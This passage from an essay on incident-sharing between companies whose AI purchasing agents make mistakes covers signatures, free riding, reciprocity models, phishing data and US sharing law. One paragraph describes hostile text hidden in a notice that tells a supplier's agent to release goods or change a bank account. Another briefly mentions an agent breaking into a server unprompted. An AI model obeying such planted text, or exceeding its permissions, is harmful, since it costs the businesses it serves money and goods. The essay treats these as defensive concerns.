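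### Protecting customer data and trade secrets

The supplier may worry that the retailer has altered its records or left out something damaging. The retailer can help with the first worry by sending a hash of its full log with the first notice. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code, so an investigator can later confirm that nobody has edited the log since. The supplier can't work out the log's contents from the hash. The hash doesn't show that the log was accurate to begin with, because an agent could have faked entries before the retailer computed the hash.

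Reports sent to a shared exchange need stronger protection because more people may read them. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend categories instead of free text, each broad enough to contain several reports. Other companies can learn what to check from "Wrong unit, retail, loss under $50,000", but a paragraph about hand soap and hospitals would identify the supplier.

Publishing only totals doesn't remove the risk. Suppose an exchange publishes a category once it holds five reports. A competitor that suspects an incident at the retailer could file four false reports in the same category. If the category then appears, at least one other company has reported such an incident. To prevent this, the exchange would need to verify its reporters and limit how many reports each can file. An attacker might also cause an incident on purpose, hoping the victim's report will reveal confidential information,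 so a company should decide before any incident which fields it will share.

### False and hostile notices

A digital signature is the usual way to check who sent a notice. The retailer signs the notice with a secret key, and the supplier checks it with a matching public key that it received when the two companies began trading. A key or phone number that arrives in the notice can't confirm the sender, because an impostor would supply its own. The notice also needs a timestamp and a unique number, or someone could copy a genuine request to hold an order and send it again a month later.

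Companies that have never dealt with each other can't exchange keys in advance. The recipient of a notice can instead call the sender's published contact or ask the marketplace to confirm the account. It can also check whether the notice contains details that an outsider would be unlikely to know, such as an order number and the exact time of a message. These checks should not delay a harmless precaution. A company that receives an unverified warning about a stolen password can change the password first and check the sender afterward.

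A notice can be an attack if an agent reads it. An attacker could hide text in the error description that instructs the supplier's agent to release goods or change a bank account. The receiving software should therefore accept only fixed fields, such as an order number and a request to hold, and leave free text for a person to read.

Large numbers of genuine but repetitive notices are a different problem, because a thousand examples of one flaw add work without helping anyone understand it. *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, by the security testing firm Pen Test Partners, describes small teams overwhelmed by AI-generated reports. If a retailer's agent makes the same unit error in 40 orders, the supplier should get one notice listing all 40 order numbers.

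A valid signature shows who sent a notice but not whether the notice is true. A retailer could send false alerts to keep scarce stock on hold while it looks for a better price. To discourage this, the supplier can count withdrawn alerts and, after three in a month, for instance, require a phone call from a buyer before it holds another order.

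## What reciprocity can and cannot achieve

A company is more willing to warn its trading partners if it expects warnings from them in return. Reciprocal terms in a contract, a marketplace's rules or a law formalize that expectation. They work best between companies that deal with each other often and can admit mistakes with little harm to themselves, and are much weaker between companies that don't know each other.

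People use the word "reciprocity" for four different arrangements:

| Term | What each side owes | In the soap trade |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual notification | A warning when its own agent's mistake affects the other | The retailer reports the unit mistake, and the supplier reports that its agent counted a repeated order twice |
| Contributor-only access | Reports to a shared pool, in exchange for the pool's warnings | Both companies report near misses to a marketplace and receive its findings |
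| Matching evidence | Records of its own side of the exchange | The retailer provides its agent's messages, and the supplier its order log and discount calculation |
| Limits on use | A promise about what it will do with the other's disclosures | The supplier doesn't treat the retailer's notice as an admission or use it to set prices |

Mutual notification requires each company to warn the other, and one company's failure to do so shouldn't release the other from its duty. If the supplier hid a mistake in March, the retailer must still warn it about the soap in April, because otherwise the hospitals would suffer for the supplier's silence. The supplier can instead face damages under the contract.

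Whoever hands over records first risks the other side reading them and then refusing to share its own. The two companies can avoid this by depositing their records with the marketplace, which releases both sets at once. Their contract should also list the records that each role must provide. Requiring equal amounts would make little sense, since one line of the retailer's log may be more informative than a week of the supplier's stock figures.

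Limits on how the recipient may use a notice matter because the notice can reveal more than the mistake it reports. When the retailer writes that it needs only 100 cases, the supplier learns how much soap the retailer sells and could use that in the next price negotiation.

### Why companies free ride

A firm free rides when it uses what others contribute and contributes nothing itself. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows how this happens in a model of two firms. Without sharing, each firm spends on security until another dollar of spending would prevent only a dollar of losses. If they share what they learn, each can reach the same level of security for less money, so both spend less and are better off. But the information a firm shares protects the other firm, so each does even better by receiving information and keeping its own. If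 both withhold information, neither gets the benefit of sharing.

Suppose that sharing a warning costs a company 1, and receiving one is worth 3:

| | Supplier shares | Supplier stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer shares** | Each gains 2 | Retailer loses 1, supplier gains 3 |
| **Retailer stays silent** | Retailer gains 3, supplier loses 1 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever the supplier does, the retailer is better off by 1 if it stays silent. The same is true for the supplier, so both end up with nothing when they could each have had 2.

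*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds competition for customers. In its model, better security attracts buyers, and firms that share more also invest more in security. This contradicts the earlier finding that sharing reduces spending, and the two models don't show which effect is larger in practice. Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing is worth more to large firms and in industries where rivals sell similar products.

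Both models concern attacks on computer systems. The soap retailer and its supplier are in a somewhat better position, since they don't compete for the same customers and both lose money when an order goes wrong. Most of their cost of sharing comes from liability, and limits on how the shared information is used can reduce that.

### Repeated dealings

Companies that trade every week have a reason to share that the table leaves out, because silence today can cost them warnings later. Let c be the cost of sharing and b the value of receiving. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a company values the next round compared with this one. It includes the chance that there will be a next round. If both companies share every time, cooperation is worth this much to each of them:

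V = (b − c) / (1 − δ)

A company that stays silent once saves c. With probability m the other company notices and never shares again, which costs the silent company everything it would have gained from the next round on, or δV. Sharing therefore holds if c ≤ mδV, which is the same as:

c(1 − δ) ≤ mδ(b − c)

With c = 1 and b = 3, the chance of noticing must be at least:

| Weight on the future (δ) | Needed chance that silence is noticed (m) |
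|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 0.06 |
| 0.7 | About 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 1 |

If δ reflects only the chance of another deal, 0.9 means the companies can expect ten deals in total, and 0.5 means two. If δ is below one-third, sharing fails even if the other company always notices when a company stays silent.

Agents that deal with strangers resemble the case with δ at 0.5 or lower. A purchasing agent can compare hundreds of suppliers and choose a new one for every order, so two companies may never trade again. Reciprocity then requires a higher chance of noticing silence, but strangers are likely to be worse at noticing it. For example, a supplier that has never sold to the retailer doesn't know that 1,200 cases is an odd quantity.

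A marketplace can change this by keeping a record of members that hid mistakes and showing it to their next partners. A company that cheats one supplier then puts its dealings with every other member at risk. Keeping such a record is easier in the shared environments with agreed rules that Reid and colleagues call federated than on the open internet, where no central authority does so. The record also requires lasting identifiers, because a deployer that can register a new agent for free can abandon a bad record and start again. The marketplace could also ask for a deposit that members lose if it catches them hiding a mistake. If sharing costs 1 and the chance of getting caught is 20%, a deposit of 5 would be enough even for a company that never expects to trade there again.

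The model's least realistic assumption is that every warning does the same harm to the company that sends it. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the chance of noticing a hidden incident is 0.5. By hiding an incident, the company risks losing 0.5 × 0.9 × 20 = 9. It will therefore admit an incident if the harm from doing so is at most 9, but hide a far more embarrassing one if the harm would be 15. Reciprocity is therefore good at getting companies to disclose routine mistakes, but getting them to disclose the worst ones still requires penalties.

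Ending cooperation forever is also too harsh, because a company that never detected its own mistake looks the same as one that hid it. If the supplier wrongly suspects the retailer in 5% of rounds, cooperation will last about 20 rounds on average. The companies would do better to ask for an explanation first, and to suspend a partner for a few months instead of permanently.

### Benefits reserved for reporters

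Access to warnings can count as the benefit B in the reporting rule, R − B ≤ q(R + P). In the earlier example, with a reporting cost of $2 million and a 20% chance of exposure, the effect of a $1 million benefit depends on who receives it:

| Who receives the $1 million benefit | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $8 million |
| Everyone, including companies exposed for hiding an incident | $8 million |
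| Everyone except companies exposed for hiding an incident | $7 million |
| Only companies that report | $3 million |

A benefit that everyone receives doesn't affect the choice, because a company gets it either way.

The difference between $7 million and $3 million is a practical problem for any exchange of warnings, because the exchange can't see who is hiding an incident. A member that hides one looks the same as a member with nothing to report. Unless the exchange can tell them apart, it can exclude the member hiding an incident only after that member is exposed, and most of the incentive to report disappears. Requiring every member to report something in the first month wouldn't help, since a company could report a trivial near miss and keep quiet about a serious one.

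Access to warnings may also be worth much less than $1 million. If it is worth $50,000 to the retailer, the penalty needed falls only from $8 million to $7.75 million, even if the exchange can identify every silent member.

### Phishing lists and threat indicators

Some of the best evidence on what companies lose by not sharing comes from phishing, in which criminals build fake bank websites to steal passwords. Banks hire "take-down" companies to get these sites removed. For *The consequence of non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* (2008), two of the larger take-down companies, each with about 50 to 100 banks as clients, gave Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton their lists of known sites. According to Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, the company hired to protect a bank didn't know about more than a third of the pages impersonating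 banks.

Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing* reports that take-down companies reckoned they removed phishing sites within hours, while researchers measured average lifetimes of days. According to CircleID (2008), sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company was unaware of them, and an average of two days longer when it learned of them some time after someone else did. Moore and Clayton estimate the extra losses at $326 million a year, using a model that *The Costs of Secrecy* quotes them as calling "rough and ready".

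The missing third is hard to dismiss, because someone else already knew about those pages. The dollar figure deserves little weight, and sites that are hard to find may also survive longer for other reasons. Antivirus companies compete and still share, so competition alone doesn't explain the refusal to share. A take-down company may see its list as a way to win clients, but keeping the list private mostly harms bank customers.

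The US government has tried to encourage sharing by making it free and easy. Since 2016 its Automated Indicator Sharing program has circulated signs of attacks, such as malicious network addresses, in machine-readable form. The program is voluntary, and participants can receive information without supplying any. In 2018 about 190 organizations outside the federal government were receiving the data but only six were sharing any, according to Defense One's *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Are Sharing Cyber Threat Data with DHS* (2018). Nextgov's *Government Makes Strides Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2020) reports six non-federal contributors and four federal ones for June 2019.

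Free riding also seems to have made the program less useful to those who received the data. DHS Office of Inspector General's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020) lists the small number of contributors among the reasons why quality had hardly improved, along with a shortage of staff and delays in technical standards. Later figures come from DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

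| Year | Non-federal participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The totals depend heavily on one or two contributors. They fell sharply in 2022, when a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million items left. They recovered in 2024, when a private security platform joined and supplied 89% of the collection open to all participants. The participant counts understate the program's reach because some participants are industry centers, which CyberScoop notes may include hundreds of organizations.

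This record fits the free-riding models, but it doesn't prove that contributor-only access would have worked better. Many recipients may have had no new indicators to offer. If the government had cut off non-contributors, some might have started contributing, while others would have lost warnings they were using. The private participants the inspectors spoke to called the program useful, though only ten of the 135 organizations approached gave any feedback.

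The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is the closest equivalent among AI developers. NIST's examples of what Forum members share include ways around a model's safety training, methods for stealing or manipulating a model, and a model's ability to help with biological weapons. A purchasing agent confusing bottles with cases fits none of these very well. The supplier that needs to know about the error is also outside the Forum, because it is a deployer and the Forum's members are large developers.

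OpenAI and Anthropic both helped found the Forum, but OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs. The two companies may have exchanged private warnings earlier without outsiders knowing. Still, a public disclosure also reached Wikimedia, which an exchange among Forum members would have left out.

### Legal protection for sharing

Only legislation can limit how regulators and outsiders use what two companies share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does this for some cybersecurity information, whether companies share it with each other or with the government. According to Mondaq, the Act limits liability, public-records requests and regulators' use of shared information, and protects companies from antitrust claims. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* adds that companies don't lose attorney-client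 privilege by sharing. The liability protection applies only to the sharing, so a victim can still sue over the incident.

The Act is due to expire on December 11, 2026, a date set by a stopgap spending bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). It first lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since passed short extensions. The one signed on February 3, 2026 applied retroactively, so it protected companies that had shared information during the gaps, but they could not have counted on that protection when they shared. Davis Wright Tremaine warns in *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) that companies can't plan around a law that keeps lapsing.

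A longer renewal depends on the annual defense bill. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version includes a ten-year extension and the Senate version does not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, wants free-speech restrictions on the cybersecurity agency in return for any long extension. On November 1, thirty-five business groups asked for the ten-year extension, arguing that AI now leaves very little time between the discovery of a weakness and an attack.

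It is unclear how much the protection changes what companies do. Computer Weekly reports that the lapse in autumn 2025 seems to have had little effect on sharing, perhaps because companies expected Congress to renew the law. The automated program had only six non-federal contributors at a time when the Act was fully in force. Companies also share through private channels that this figure doesn't include, so the Act may help more there.

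For agents, the Act's definitions are a bigger limitation than its expiry date. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) summarizes a cybersecurity threat as an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm an information system's security, availability, confidentiality or integrity. That probably covers a malicious instruction hidden in a product description and an agent that breaks into a server, even if nobody told it to. It almost certainly doesn't cover the soap order, because the purchasing agent had permission to order and nobody's computer security was at risk. A notice about the order would have no protection under the Act, even if Congress renewed the law for ten years. Lawmakers who want companies to share such failures would have to write a separate protection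 that doesn't require a threat to a computer system.

### Warnings that third parties need

Withholding warnings from companies that don't contribute can hurt people who had no say in that choice. Suppose a marketplace learns that a software update makes purchasing agents confuse units. If it warns only contributors, the other retailers will keep placing faulty orders, and hospitals will keep losing their soap. In the phishing study, too, the customers who lost money had not refused to share anything.

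The best fix is to send urgent warnings to everyone affected and reserve later analysis for contributors. A retailer that contributes nothing would still be told which update to switch off, but only contributors would learn how often each product fails, which tests catch the fault and how their own error rate compares with others'.

This weakens the incentive to report, because urgent warnings may be the most valuable thing the pool offers. If $600,000 of the $1 million benefit comes from urgent warnings that go to everyone, only $400,000 still depends on reporting. The penalty needed then rises from $3 million to $6 million. This is a reason to rely more on penalties and audits than on withholding warnings, since a non-contributor's customers shouldn't be harmed by its free riding.

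### Companies with little to give

A small shop with one AI purchasing agent may go years without a failure worth reporting, and it may miss the failures it does have. The International Center for Law & Economics argues in comments to NIST that legal uncertainty about monitoring leads deployers, especially smaller ones, to delay or limit spending on monitoring. An exchange that demanded a certain number of reports would exclude the companies that most need its help, or encourage them to send in trivial reports.

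Membership should therefore depend on things any company can do, such as keeping traces, answering a counterparty's questions and filing the quarterly pooled report, even when there are no near misses to list. These reports would help the exchange distinguish members that withhold near misses from those with none to report, provided the marketplace checks a few of the empty reports against the traces.

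Small companies can also contribute through their suppliers. The platform that revived the government's indicator program in 2024 passes on data from its own customers. A company that provides purchasing agents to 2,000 shops could likewise pass on their unit errors without naming the shops. The shops would need to agree in advance, and someone other than the provider should check its figures.

### Exchanges between rivals

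Suppliers that meet to discuss their agents' failures could also discuss prices. Even honest notices can help them coordinate. If one soap maker reports that a mistaken order has tied up 3,000 of its 4,000 cases, its rivals know that it can't compete for new customers this week, and a pricing agent that reads the report could raise prices within minutes. Gal-Or and Ghose's result suggests that sharing is most valuable in the highly competitive industries where collusion would do a lot of damage, which makes this risk harder to avoid.

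The 2015 Act deals with this by exempting the exchange of threat information from antitrust law, but it states that it doesn't permit price-fixing or the exchange of price or cost information. A rule for agents could draw a similar line. Direct notices would go only to the counterparty and others affected. Pooled reports would go to an independent operator, which would remove prices, stock levels and customers' names and publish its findings after a delay. Members would also have to keep the reports away from any agent or employee that sets prices.

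Large members could also misuse an exchange by keeping a new competitor out. Publishing the conditions for joining and letting excluded organizations appeal to an outside body would make that harder.

### Agreements to stay silent

Mutual silence is also a solution to the repeated game, because two companies that trade every week can reward each other for silence as easily as for openness. If the retailer doesn't report the supplier's double-counted order and the supplier doesn't report the retailer's unit mistake, both avoid an investigation, and the hospitals never find out why they had no soap. A closer relationship makes this easier, so the conditions that make private warnings likely also make public silence likely. The two companies may even warn each other promptly while hiding the incident from everyone else.

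Contracts can discourage reporting, because a confidentiality clause that covers incidents would let each company sue the other for reporting one. A law should therefore make such clauses unenforceable against reports to an authority and notices to people who were harmed, while still letting the companies keep prices and recipes confidential.

The other repair is to make each company doubt that its partner will stay silent. In Denmark's aviation system, a controller loses protection if a pilot reports the same event and the controller doesn't. Competition authorities similarly let the first cartel member to confess escape punishment in some cases. Suppose the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that the supplier will report the soap order. Including the 20% chance that the order is discovered some other way, the total chance of exposure is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. The penalty needed to discourage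 silence falls from $8 million to about $1.33 million.

That works only if the supplier has something to gain by reporting first, such as protection from a fine. It works less well between companies that depend on each other, because a supplier that reports its largest customer may lose the account. Random checks of traces don't depend on either company's willingness to report the other, and neither do reports from the carrier or an employee, as long as the law protects them from retaliation. The hospitals could also report, but they know only that the soap didn't arrive.
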